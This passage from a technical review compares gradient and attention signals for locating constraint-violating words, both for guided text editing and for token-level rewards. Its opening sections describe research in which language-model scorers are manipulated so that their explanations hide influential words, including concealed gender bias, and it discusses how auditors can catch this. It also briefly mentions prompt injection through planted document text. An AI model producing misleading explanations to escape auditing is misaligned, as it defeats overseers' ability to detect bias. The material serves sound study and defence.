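Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies from the recurrent models and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated attention. They still gave the manipulated highlights an average trust rating of 2.67 out of 4, against 3.00 for the ordinary ones. Highlights from an alternative model of Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind scored only 1.00, because they usually fell on a single uninformative word. The sample is very small, but it shows that a false explanation can be convincing. According to Luo and colleagues, an unfaithful explanation that users trust may be the worst case.

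### Pointing gradients at other words

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to give nearly the same output for every text while having large gradients at chosen tokens. They then merged it with an existing classifier. In the merged model, the original classifier determines the predictions and the added network dominates the gradients.

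This is possible because a function can be steep without rising far. Adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to an energy changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its slope by as much as 1. The resulting gradient correctly describes how the merged energy responds to tiny movements of the embedding, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if an editor replaced the word.

The merged and original BERT models made the same prediction for 99% of texts in sentiment analysis and 98% in inference. The table shows how often the highest-scoring token was one the researchers targeted, either the first word or any common function word such as "the".

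| Task and target | Gradient times input, original | Gradient times input, merged | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first word | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Inference, first word | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Sentiment, function words | 13.9% | 97.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Inference, function words | 5.1% | 79.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

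The manipulation was less effective in question answering, where the first word ranked highest in 49% of texts. It mostly failed against integrated gradients because they depend on the model's outputs along a whole path, and the merged model computes almost the same function as the original. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original sentiment classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of texts.

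These scores use the absolute value of gradient times input, but another experiment in the paper uses the gradient norm. A program repeatedly replaced the token with the highest norm until the prediction changed. With the original sentiment model, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of texts. After the manipulation towards the first word, about the same share (31.4%) needed two, because the program usually replaced that word first.

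The method could also hide bias. In a classifier that distinguishes surgeons from physicians, gender pronouns had gradient scores 15% above the average token. After the merger, their scores were 56% below average, though integrated gradients still ranked them well above average.

Both manipulations require control over the scorer's parameters, so someone who can only submit comments to a moderation system can't do either. To hide words from attention, the person altering the model has to choose the words and train the scorer on its task with the penalty. Redirecting gradients doesn't require retraining the scorer. The same added network can be used with several scorers, and Wang and colleagues reused one from sentiment analysis in their gender experiment. But the added network makes the scorer larger, turning a BERT-base model into one the size of BERT-large. A buyer who expected the smaller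 model might notice the difference, though they may not be able to tell from the parameters what was added.

### Training for more faithful attention

Developers can also use this freedom to make a signal more informative, as ToxiTrace does with gradients. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried it with attention in their study of five encoders, where a learned score s for each word multiplies its attention weight:

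contribution of a token = α × s × its vector

A word such as "idiot" can then keep a large influence in every text, even when the encoder has spread the word's information elsewhere. The classifiers' accuracy stayed about the same.

Their results show how often deleting the highest-scoring token changed the verdict. They are averaged over all five encoders and datasets, with a scaled dot-product attention layer like the one in transformers. The last column is for a version that learns a separate weight for each dimension of a word's embedding.

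| Ranking | Ordinary model | Model with word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Weight times gradient | 8.2% | 12.6% |

The plain attention weight became slightly less useful, probably because it no longer gives a token's full share, which is now its weight α times its word score s. For example, if "waiter" has a weight of 0.5 and a word score of 0.2, its share is 0.1. If "idiot" has a weight of 0.2 and a word score of 3, its share is 0.6, despite its lower weight. The gradient with respect to the weight depends on s. Developers who train a scorer this way should therefore not use raw attention weights for localisation.

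### Ordinary scorers and untrusted suppliers

Experiments that deliberately manipulate a model show that a scorer can be accurate while its signals are wrong, but they don't show that this is common. Ordinary scorers aren't trained to mislead their users, so the experiments on normally trained models are more relevant to them. Those experiments give a reason to be cautious about raw attention whenever an encoder has mixed information from different words, but they don't raise a comparable doubt about the gradient norm.

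A user who trains the scorer can retrain it from different random starting values and see which words stay highlighted. Highlights that change between runs depend partly on chance, though even stable ones may be wrong. An automatic editor has a more direct check because it rescores the text after each edit. If changing the selected words doesn't lower the energy, either the localisation or the edit was poor.

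When an auditor doesn't trust the supplier, neither signal is good evidence that a word has no effect on the score. An auditor who suspects gender bias should change "she" to "he", along with any other words that reveal gender, and compare the scores. This works against both manipulations because the altered models' scores still depend on the hidden words. The replacement texts should read naturally, since a supplier could design a scorer to treat texts with gaps differently.

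Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. Misleading gradients don't affect LIME, for example, because it uses only the scorer's outputs. Other researchers have found ways to fool LIME, however, and whether one model could fool every method at once is unknown. Comparing attention with gradients is a weak check, because the two often disagree even in scorers that haven't been manipulated. The auditor could also train the scorer further to remove a manipulation, but if the highlighted words then changed, the auditor couldn't tell whether the supplier had tampered with the original or the extra training had caused the change.

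## Tests by editing the located words

Located words are useful to an automatic editor if changing them makes the text pass, even if they don't explain how the scorer reached its score. A researcher can compare the two methods by running the same editor on the same texts, once with words selected by gradient norm and once with words selected by attention. If more of the edited texts meet the constraint in one case, the difference comes from how the words were located.

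The editor has to stay the same because complete editing systems differ in more than how they find the words. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes several programs that mask toxic words and fill the gaps. CondBERT finds the words with a classifier that ignores word order, and fills the gaps with BERT. MaRCo finds them by comparing two language models, one trained on toxic text and one on harmless text, and combines both with a third model to write the replacements. If one of these programs did better than the other, or than LEWIS with its trained editor, the reason could be the words it masked or the replacements it wrote.

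### The editing procedure

The 2024 editor by Son and Lee masks all the located tokens at once, because the masked language model tended to produce toxic replacements when other toxic words were left in the text. The model then predicts the k most likely replacements for each masked token. Ten candidates for each of five masked tokens give 100,000 possible texts.

Exhaustive search scores every combination. Son and Lee estimated that this would take about 340 hours for 2,500 texts with ten candidates per gap. Beam search took 1.2 hours because it fills the gaps from left to right and keeps only the few best partial texts after each one. It ranks them by a total energy:

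E_total = w_f E_fluency + w_c E_constraint

E_fluency is the negative log probability of the text under a language model, and the weights w_f and w_c balance fluency against the constraint. A faster version ranks the partial texts by fluency alone and uses the constraint only at the end.

The final choice is the most fluent text that meets the constraint. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the candidates to replace "idiot" are as follows, with invented energies:

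| Replacement | Fluency energy | Constraint energy |
|---|---|---|
| fool | 30 | 2.00 |
| student | 32 | 0.03 |
| teapot | 45 | 0.01 |

"Fool" is the most fluent candidate but fails the threshold, so the program picks "student". If no candidate passed, it would pick the one with the lowest total energy.

The 2024 editor replaces each token with one other token, so it can't insert or delete words. In the later version, Son and colleagues replace each toxic or contradictory span with three masks, because three was the average length of the spans that people had marked. The search keeps replacements of zero to three tokens as candidates, so it can delete a span instead of rewriting it.

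### Gradient norm against attention

Son and Lee compared the two signals on three tasks: making text non-toxic, positive or formal. The table shows the share of edited texts that a separate classifier judged toxic, positive or formal. Lower is better for toxicity, and higher for the other two.

| Search | Signal | Toxic | Positive | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, total energy | Gradient norm | 0.014 | 0.478 | 0.650 |
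| Beam, total energy | Attention | 0.024 | 0.460 | 0.456 |
| Beam, fluency first | Gradient norm | 0.014 | 0.478 | 0.641 |
| Beam, fluency first | Attention | 0.024 | 0.460 | 0.459 |
| Exhaustive | Gradient norm | 0.021 | 0.478 | 0.453 |
| Exhaustive | Attention | 0.021 | 0.434 | 0.444 |

The gradient norm never did worse than attention, but its lead on toxicity is tiny. The paper doesn't give the sample size. The toxicity rates fit 287 texts, in which case beam search would have left four toxic texts with the gradient norm and seven with attention. Son and Lee call this a large margin, but a difference of three texts could easily be chance. The sentiment rates fit a sample of 113, with 54 positive results against 52 under beam search.

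All the figures come from single runs. Beam search is deterministic, so repeating it on the same texts with the same scorer would give the same result, but a newly trained scorer or a new sample of texts might give a different one.

The lead on formality is much larger. If the comparison used the whole test set of 1,416 sentences, the gradient norm made about 275 more sentences formal than attention did under beam search with total energy. Under exhaustive search, the lead shrinks to about 13. Exhaustive search checks every combination of candidates, but in Son and Lee's timing tests it was practical only with three to five candidates per gap, compared with ten for beam search. If the same limit applied here, the list may often have lacked a suitable formal word. A longer list would then help only when the located words have formal equivalents, and the gradient norm may select such words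 more often.

Capital letters may also account for part of the lead. When Son and Lee lowercased formal sentences, the share that the outside classifier judged informal rose from 0.02 to 0.77. If a signal often selects an uncapitalised first word, the editor could capitalise it and the classifier could then judge the sentence formal, even if the rest of the sentence stayed the same.

Edits based on the gradient norm were also more fluent than those based on attention weights, at least as measured by perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. With beam search and total energy, perplexity for formality was 47 with the gradient norm and 111 with attention weights. For sentiment it was 59 and 76, and for toxicity it was about the same with both.

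Changing the scorer's training affected toxicity more than changing the signal used to locate words. With the same beam search and the gradient norm, 18 of 287 texts remained toxic when the scorer was trained on yes-or-no labels, compared with four when it was trained on graded labels. Because the scorer both locates words and ranks replacements, the improvement could come from either step or both.

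Neither version of the work includes a comparison with randomly chosen words, which would show how much of the success the editor could achieve without useful locations. The closest evidence comes from *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), which describes a program that searches for small edits that flip a classifier's prediction. On all three of its tasks, masking words chosen by gradient rather than at random produced edits that flipped more predictions, changed less text and were more fluent. But the two editors were also trained with different masks, so they may have differed in skill as well as in the locations they were given.

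### Locations for a language model

Son and colleagues chose a signal for each task based on the localisation tests, then tested whether its locations help a general-purpose language model to edit. They didn't repeat the editing comparison between the two signals. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, edited without locations, with locations it had first listed itself, or with the scorer's locations. For the question-answer pairs in Set-LConVQA, they also gave it the true locations.

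The table shows the share of edited texts that met the constraint according to outside evaluators. Attention picked the faulty pairs and sentences in the first two rows, and the gradient norm picked the words in the third.

| Task | No locations | Editor's own | Scorer's | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer pairs | 0.334 | 0.363 | 0.450 | 0.477 |
| Sets of sentences | about 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.210 | not reported |
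| Contradiction avoidance | 0.942 | 0.921 | 0.900 | not reported |

On question-answer pairs, the scorer's locations helped the language model repair about 35 more of the 300 sets, a gain of nearly three standard errors. With the true locations, the model repaired only about eight more than with the scorer's. This fits the earlier localisation test, in which attention found exactly the right pairs in almost every set.

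Even with the true locations, the language model failed on more than half of the sets, so better localisation could add little to its result. The scorer-guided editor succeeded on 97.0% of the sets, which suggests that a better editor could double the language model's result. However, the scorer-guided editor's search was easy because most answers are a single word such as "yes" or "no", and it could make up to eight rounds of edits while the language model had one.

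On contradiction avoidance, using the scorer's locations lowered the result from 0.942 to 0.900, a difference of about 130 of the 3,105 texts. The language model's own locations also lowered the result, so the scorer's errors can't be the whole explanation.

Many of these texts may have needed no repair. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written them when asked for consistent statements, and any text that the scorer gave less than a 99% probability of consistency went to the editor. In a similar experiment with three smaller language models, outside classifiers found contradictions in only 5% to 13% of the texts that failed this test. An editor that receives a sound sentence with gaps has to fill them and may introduce an error, whereas an editor without locations can leave the sentence alone. Son and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

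For toxicity, every text passed with either source of locations, so the pass rate can't distinguish the two. The average toxicity rating was 0.109 with the scorer's locations and 0.137 with the language model's own.

### Two constraints at once

A text can break several constraints, and repairing one violation may leave another or create a new one. To test this, Son and colleagues took contradictory pairs of sentences and used a language model to make the second sentence of each pair toxic. They kept 561 pairs that outside classifiers labeled both toxic and contradictory.

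Each constraint has its own scorer, and the program combines the spans that the scorers select. If the toxicity scorer selects "idiot" and the contradiction scorer selects "nominated" in "The idiot director was nominated", the editor receives both words. The scorer-guided editor adds both scorers' energies to the total and accepts a text only if it passes both thresholds.

The table gives the percentage of texts that met both constraints or only the toxicity constraint. The last column is BERTScore, which uses a language model's embeddings to measure how similar the edited text is to the original. Identical texts score 1.

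| Editor and locations | Both met | Only non-toxic | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no locations | 66.7% | 32.4% | 0.45 |
| Language model, its own from one prompt | 61.7% | 38.1% | 0.51 |
| Language model, its own from separate prompts | 80.0% | 19.7% | 0.43 |
| Language model, scorers' | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.46 |
| Scorer-guided editor, scorers' | 86.8% | 10.6% | 0.39 |

The language model had only 18 more successes with the scorers' locations than without any locations, and that difference could be chance. It had about 74 more when it searched for each kind of violation separately. When it was asked to find both kinds in one prompt, it did worse than with no locations. The way a user asks for the locations can therefore matter more than whether they come from a scorer or a language model.

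Nearly all the failures were texts that were no longer toxic but still contradicted the premise. Finding contradictory words is also the task on which the scorer had lower recall than the language models, so the words it missed may explain why its locations helped less. Son and colleagues likewise suggest that Qwen's better localisation is part of the reason.

### Missed words and extra words

Son and colleagues consider marking extra words less harmful than missing some, because an editor can keep a harmless word. As evidence, they cite the toxicity results, in which the scorer's locations led to less toxic text than Qwen's, even though Qwen's had higher precision in the test against human marks.

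This shows that lower precision did not visibly harm toxicity control. The two methods had almost the same recall, so the result doesn't show whether missing words harms it. The extra words may even have helped by giving the editor more of the text to rewrite. A direct test would take the marked spans, remove a faulty word from some, add a harmless word to others, and compare the edited texts.

The editor's ability to keep a harmless word also depends on its input. In the toxicity experiment, the language model received only the masked text, so it could restore a hidden word only by predicting it from context. It could probably predict "the", but not a person's name. The masked language model has the same difficulty. For contradictions, the prompt also included the original sentence, which makes restoring a word easier but doesn't guarantee it.

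In the example about the Egyptian film, both the language model and the scorer-guided editor removed the contradiction but also dropped the title, *Destiny*. In an example from Son and Lee, a speaker says "Darn them" and then contrasts England with English football. The edit replaced "Darn them" with "That's right" but also changed "England" to "English" and removed "football", so the contrast no longer makes sense. The edits in both examples count as successes if only the constraint is measured.

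Editing extra words changes the text more as the number of rounds grows. Son and Lee allowed up to ten rounds of five words each for formality, and the edited sentences had an average BERTScore of only 0.31 against their sources. Formal versions written by people scored 0.72, so the task didn't require that much change. On toxicity, with at most three rounds, the average was 0.92. MuCoLa, which adjusts the embeddings of the whole text, scored 0.13 there, so editing selected words still preserved far more than rewriting everything.

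If p is the probability that a word is responsible for the violation, selecting it is worthwhile when

p > C_extra / (C_extra + C_missed)

where C_extra is the cost of selecting a harmless word and C_missed is the cost of missing a faulty one. If a missed word costs nine times as much, the editor should select any word with a probability above 10%. A program that removes insults from a chatbot's draft may be in this position. For a contract or a quotation, where an unwanted change could be as bad as the violation, the costs may be equal and the cut-off rises to 50%. Neither gradient norms nor attention weights are probabilities, so a user can't apply this formula to them directly. The above-average rule ignores the costs altogether.

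### Good editors and repeated errors

A capable editor can fix a text even when the method has located the wrong words. Suppose the premise is that a film was not nominated and the faulty sentence is "The film was nominated". People would probably mark "nominated", but if a method selects only "was", the editor can replace it with "was never", and the text passes. A weak editor can also fail when given the right word, for instance by replacing "idiot" with "fool", which is still an insult. The result of an edit is therefore poor evidence about which words caused the verdict. It measures how well the locations suit that editor, which may be all that the editor's user needs to know.

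*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* raises the same problem for research that tries to locate behaviours in the internal components of language models. Researchers often test a suspected component by editing its activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The paper gives an example in which this evidence looks strong but the localisation clearly fails. Tests that edit words in a text also infer a correct location from a successful edit.

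Using one scorer for both jobs can also hide its errors. For example, the toxicity scorer rejects a harmless news report because of the word "black". If its gradient norm is highest at that word and its energy favours replacements without it, the edited report passes and the procedure appears, by that scorer's measure, to have worked. If the scorer gives an insult a low toxicity score, the procedure may leave the insult in place or even use it to replace another.

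The results on sets of sentences suggest that this matters in practice. In Son and colleagues' tests, the scorer passed 66.0% of the texts from the scorer-guided editor, while GPT-5 mini passed only 41.3%, a difference of about 74 of the 300 sets. When the language model edited texts using the same scorer's locations, the scorer passed fewer of them than GPT-5 mini did, 16.3% against 21.0%. The scorer passed more of the original texts and of the language model's other edits, but by at most 4 percentage points. The gap was large only for texts chosen to lower the scorer's energy. Son and colleagues cite earlier work in which these scorers checked consistency more accurately than general language models, so some of GPT-5 mini's rejections may be wrong, but accuracy on ordinary sets doesn't guarantee accuracy on texts that a search has selected for low energy.

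### What outside evaluators can correct

The main results avoid this by using other models as judges. Perspective, an online service, evaluates toxicity, three classifiers evaluate contradictions, and GPT-5 mini evaluates sets. An outside evaluator can catch an insult that the scorer doesn't recognise, unless it has the same weakness. One of the three contradiction classifiers may well make the same mistakes as the contradiction scorer, because both are RoBERTa-large models trained on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI.

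Outside evaluators are less useful for detecting needless edits. If the editor removes "black" from the harmless news report, a toxicity classifier will count the edit as a success because the text is still harmless. BERTScore will fall slightly, but it would also fall if the editor had removed a real insult. A person would have to compare the two versions to notice the damage.

The selection of test texts also limits which failures an outside evaluator can find. For toxicity and contradiction avoidance, Son and colleagues tested only texts that the scorer had rejected. A toxic text that the scorer wrongly accepted never reached the editor, so it doesn't count against the method. The experiment with two constraints is better in this respect because outside classifiers chose its texts.

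## Tests on large language models

Nearly all the transformers in the tests above are encoders such as BERT. Most large language models are decoders, in which each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. A developer can turn a decoder into a scorer by adding an output layer that produces a number. Reward models, which estimate how much people would like an answer, work this way. A user can also ask an ordinary language model for a verdict such as "toxic" or "harmless". Gradient norms and attention weights exist in both cases, but a program has to read them from different places than in BERT.

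### Reading the signals from a decoder

A decoder has no CLS token, so the attention weights must come from another position. In a reward model, they come from the last token, whose vector the output layer uses because only that token can draw on the whole text. When a language model writes its verdict, they come from the position that produces the verdict word. For longer outputs, the weights can be averaged over all the generated tokens, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does.

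Information moves only forwards, so words before an insult can't carry information about it. In "The waiter was an idiot today", the vector at "today" may contain information about "idiot", but the vector at "waiter" can't. A large attention weight on "today" could therefore still reflect the insult.

To compute a gradient norm, the program needs a number to differentiate. A reward model supplies one. For a written verdict, researchers often use a contrastive gradient, which compares the verdict with an alternative called the foil:

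s = ‖∇(q(toxic) − q(harmless))‖

where q is the model's output for each word. A token that raises both outputs at the same rate gets a score of 0. The instructions in the prompt get token scores too, so a program that uses the above-average rule should take the average over the comment alone.

### The first token

Large language models give much of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), this token need not be a special start marker. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the pattern to left-to-right reading. Every later position can attend to the first token, which receives no information from other tokens and is therefore a convenient place for surplus attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the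 pattern keeps a model from mixing too much information between positions.

Like BERT's SEP token, the first token has short value vectors, and its large weight can make the above-average rule miss the offending word. A program can always ignore SEP, but the first token may itself be the offending word, as in "Idiots run this restaurant". It is safer to put a start marker in front of the text, if the model doesn't already have one, and ignore the marker's weight.

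### Access and cost

Computing gradients requires the model's weights and a backward pass. Companies that offer a closed model through an online interface usually return only text, sometimes with token probabilities, so their customers can't compute gradients or read attention weights. Customers can still remove words and compare the outputs, or prompt the model to identify the words that violate the constraint.

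The backward pass takes more computation on an open large language model than it did on BERT. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, left out the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 because they lacked the computing power for its gradients. Attention weights can also require extra computation, because fast implementations don't store them and a program has to recompute them. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their attention method, including the recomputation, was more than twice as fast as a forward pass and eight times as fast as a backward pass.

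A smaller model may be able to replace a large one for measuring which parts of a prompt affect the answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, removed sentences from a prompt one at a time and measured how much each removal lowered the probability of the model's answer. The effects in a 70-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 0.88 with those in a 1-billion-parameter one. They also tried attention weights and gradient norms from the large model, but measuring the effects of removing sentences with a small model gave a better balance of speed and accuracy. This method needs an open smaller model from the same family, and they tested it on questions about documents, not on constraint violations.

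### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested gradient norms on Gemma-2b, a decoder with about 2 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of sentences about films, the sentiment of film reviews, and the topics of news articles. They used a version fine-tuned for each task and a general instruction-following version without further training.

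Their test avoids the damaged sentences that make deletion results hard to interpret. A localisation method ranks the tokens by their effect on the verdict compared with the foil. The program masks the top 10%, and a separate language model fills the gaps with text that fits the foil. The program repeats this with another 10% until the verdict changes or it has masked 50% of the tokens. A faithful method should change the verdict with fewer masked tokens.

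Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh checked whether the replacements kept the film sentences normal for Gemma by measuring the probability it assigned to each edited sentence. They counted a text as abnormal if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. For the instruction-following version, mask tokens made 93% to 99% of texts abnormal, depending on the localisation method, and deletion made 20% to 81% abnormal. Fluent replacements made 1% to 11% abnormal. If the verdict changes on a text with fluent replacements, broken language is therefore less likely to be the cause.

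The table gives the percentage of tokens masked, averaged over three editing models and 200 texts per task. Lower is better, and a verdict that never changed counts as 50%.

| Method | Fine-tuned: sentences | Fine-tuned: reviews | Fine-tuned: news | General: sentences | General: reviews | General: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L2 | 33.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
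| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Removing one token at a time | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 | 43.5 | 42.9 |
| Random order | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to the effects of removing random sets of tokens. On the fine-tuned model's two sentiment tasks, the gradient norm did best, and the L1 norm did about as well. Integrated gradients did no better than a random order, but the test used only five steps, far fewer than the method usually needs.

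On film sentences, the gradient norm's lead over a random order fell from about 11 percentage points to about 3 when the model wasn't fine-tuned. On news, the norm was slightly worse than random. These results favour using the norm with a decoder trained as a scorer rather than with a general assistant asked for a verdict. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't test attention weights, so their ranking can't show whether gradient norms or attention weights are better.

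Fluent replacement also has a weakness. The editing model is given the verdict it has to produce, so it may replace a harmless word with "terrible" and change the verdict even though the original word had nothing to do with it. The random order gives some idea of how often this happens, and its averages of 43% to 46% suggest that the editors usually failed when they had poor locations.

Deletion may be good enough for testing localisation methods on a fine-tuned scorer. With the fine-tuned Gemma, the methods ranked similarly whether the test used deletion, mask tokens or fluent text. With the general version, only the three editing models gave similar rankings.

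### Both signals on the same prompts

None of these studies compares how well gradient norms and attention weights find the words that violate a constraint in a text scored by a large language model. The closest studies compare methods for finding the part of a prompt that led to an output.

Ye and colleagues included one decisive example in prompts that teach a rule by demonstration. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which fits either adding two letters or doubling their number. The decisive example, "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good method should rank this example among the top two, because identifying the rule requires it and one other. They fine-tuned six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on each task and added up the token scores within each example.

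The gradient norm usually beat gradient times input and integrated gradients, while attention weights were generally inaccurate. This agrees with the tests of planted words in BERT. But the gradient norm did not work reliably across tasks, and three of the six tasks were hard for every method. Gradient methods also tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example it had used worked better in larger models on at least some tasks.

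The attention sink at the first token may have contributed to attention's poor results. The decisive example was never first in the prompt, so it could have ranked lower if the first example's total included the sink. Ye and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Even removing examples one at a time often failed to find the decisive one, because the models had default rules. In a task that required picking a letter from a string, Gemma-2-2B without the decisive example was right 98% of the time when its default rule was the correct one, and 0.5% of the time when the other rule was. A toxicity scorer could have a similar default. If it rejects every comment it scores with low confidence, there may be no single word that accounts for the verdict.

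Cohen-Wang and colleagues think the main problem with attention is the usual practice of averaging over heads. In one example, a model answered a question about field goals in an American football game. One head attended to the distances of the kicks, while two others attended to unrelated words. Their method, AT2, therefore learns a coefficient θ for each head h:

token score = Σ θ_h α_t⁽ʰ⁾, over all heads in all layers

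Learning the coefficients involved hiding random parts of 2,000 prompts and recording how the probability of the output changed. This took about 64,000 forward passes, but the same coefficients worked on new texts. Coefficients learned from a general dataset did about as well as task-specific ones.

"Learning to Attribute with Attention" compared AT2 with average attention and the L1 gradient norm by removing the five highest-scoring words or sentences and measuring how much less likely the output became. AT2 consistently beat both, and average attention did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models tested. The comparison favours AT2 because it learned from the effects of hiding text, which the test also measures. Hiding text can also produce abnormal inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that blocking attention to the selected words made most texts abnormal for their general model.

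Choosing an attention layer for a scorer normally requires texts with marked spans, but a developer could instead learn AT2's coefficients from how the scorer's output changes when words are hidden. No one has tested whether this would find toxic or contradictory words, and a scorer that gives strange results for incomplete text would lead to the wrong coefficients.

Research on attacks comes closer to localising a violation. An attacker may hide an instruction in a document to make a language model produce a harmful answer, and an investigator then wants to find the responsible passage. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention for this. It argues that gradients can be noisy and trace outputs less accurately, citing *TracLLM* (2025), an earlier method based on removing text. This disagrees with the results of Ye and colleagues, possibly because a planted passage is a larger target than a word. Attention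 also did better on whole question-answer pairs than on contradictory words.

### Attention to the words of a constraint

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, used attention to predict whether an answer would break a constraint. They treat a factual question as a set of constraints. For example, a request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 constrains the author and the date. Just before the model answers, they measure the attention from the last token of the prompt to the words that state each constraint.

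For each head, the program keeps the largest weight on any word of the constraint. A simple classifier then estimates the probability that the answer will meet it:

P(met) = σ(w·A + b)

where A lists these weights for every head in every layer, σ is the sigmoid function, and the classifier learns w and b from answers already marked right or wrong. The researchers tested it on more than 40,000 prompts with three sizes of Llama 2. Low attention to the constraint usually went with a wrong answer.

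Each score is the chance that a random correct answer is rated above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the attention classifier scored 0.81 on basketball players' birth years, and the model's own confidence scored 0.82. On citizenship, the classifier scored 0.71 and confidence scored 0.51. Across all the datasets, the two methods were about equally good. The classifier can also indicate which of two constraints will fail, and for the two smaller models it could often make its prediction halfway through the model's computation.

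This method predicts whether an answer violates a constraint, but it does not find the faulty words in the answer. The program must be given the words in the prompt that state the constraint. If the model names a Hemingway novel from 1952, low attention to "1923–1939" may predict the error, but someone still has to find the title in the answer. LASER-EDIT also selects words that receive a lot of attention, whereas here a violation is more likely when the constraint words receive little.

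Low attention may partly reflect that the model has learned little about the subject. Yuksekgonul and colleagues predicted basketball players' popularity from the attention to their names, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65. This result is useful for flagging doubtful answers, but it doesn't support using attention to choose which words to edit.

### Spreading a reward over tokens

A developer often trains a language model by having it write answers and rewarding it with a reward model's score. The model normally gets one reward at the end of each answer, so it is hard to learn which tokens earned it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each token a share of the reward:

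token reward = α_t × r

Here r is the score for the whole answer, and α_t is the reward model's attention from the last token to token t, averaged over the heads of the last layer. The weights are rescaled to add up to 1 over the answer, which leaves out any attention sink at the start of the prompt.

As a control, they also divided the reward equally among the tokens. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals:

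| Task | Attention shares | Equal shares | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

On dialogue, equal shares achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the gain came from giving rewards throughout the answer rather than from the choice of tokens. The differences on summaries could be due to chance. The film reviews are better evidence for attention, because equal shares did worse there than a single reward at the end. Using attention from the model being trained instead of the reward model also brought little benefit on that task, so the reward model's attention weights probably contain useful information.

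The gain still doesn't show that attention located the right tokens, because the weights could help simply by placing rewards at convenient points in the answer. A better control would shuffle the same weights among the tokens. Chan and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their token rewards is also best under the original reward, but the proof holds for any weights, including wrong ones, so poor localisation need not change the goal of training.

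Attention weights are never negative, so all the tokens in an answer get rewards of the same sign. If an answer scores −2 and "stupid" and "helpful" have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, their rewards are −1 and −0.6, so training discourages both words. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest signed methods such as DeepLIFT, which require more computation.

Some newer methods use gradients instead. *Grad2Reward* (2026) asks a language model to judge an answer and computes gradient times input for the word that states its decision. It then uses a softmax to convert the results into positive shares, so a token that counted against the decision gets a small share rather than a negative one.

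*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how much the reward would change if a padding token, which normally just fills empty space, replaced each token. To a first approximation, this is

token score ≈ (x − x_pad) · ∇R

where R is the reward, and x and x_pad are the embeddings of the token and the padding token. Unlike ordinary gradient times input, it compares the token with an entry in the model's vocabulary instead of a vector of zeros.

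Even an accurate token score may not be the right measure for training. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) points out that training changes the probability of a token, so a developer must know how that change would affect the reward. If the model becomes less likely to write "idiot" but more likely to write "fool", the reward may hardly improve.

*RED* (2024) uses neither attention nor gradients. It scores the answer after each token and gives every token the change in score it produced. This takes only one forward pass, because a decoder's vector at each position depends only on the text so far. If a toxicity scorer gave "I", "I hate" and "I hate women" scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.5, for example, "women" would get 2.2 and "hate" only 0.2, although most people would mark "hate".
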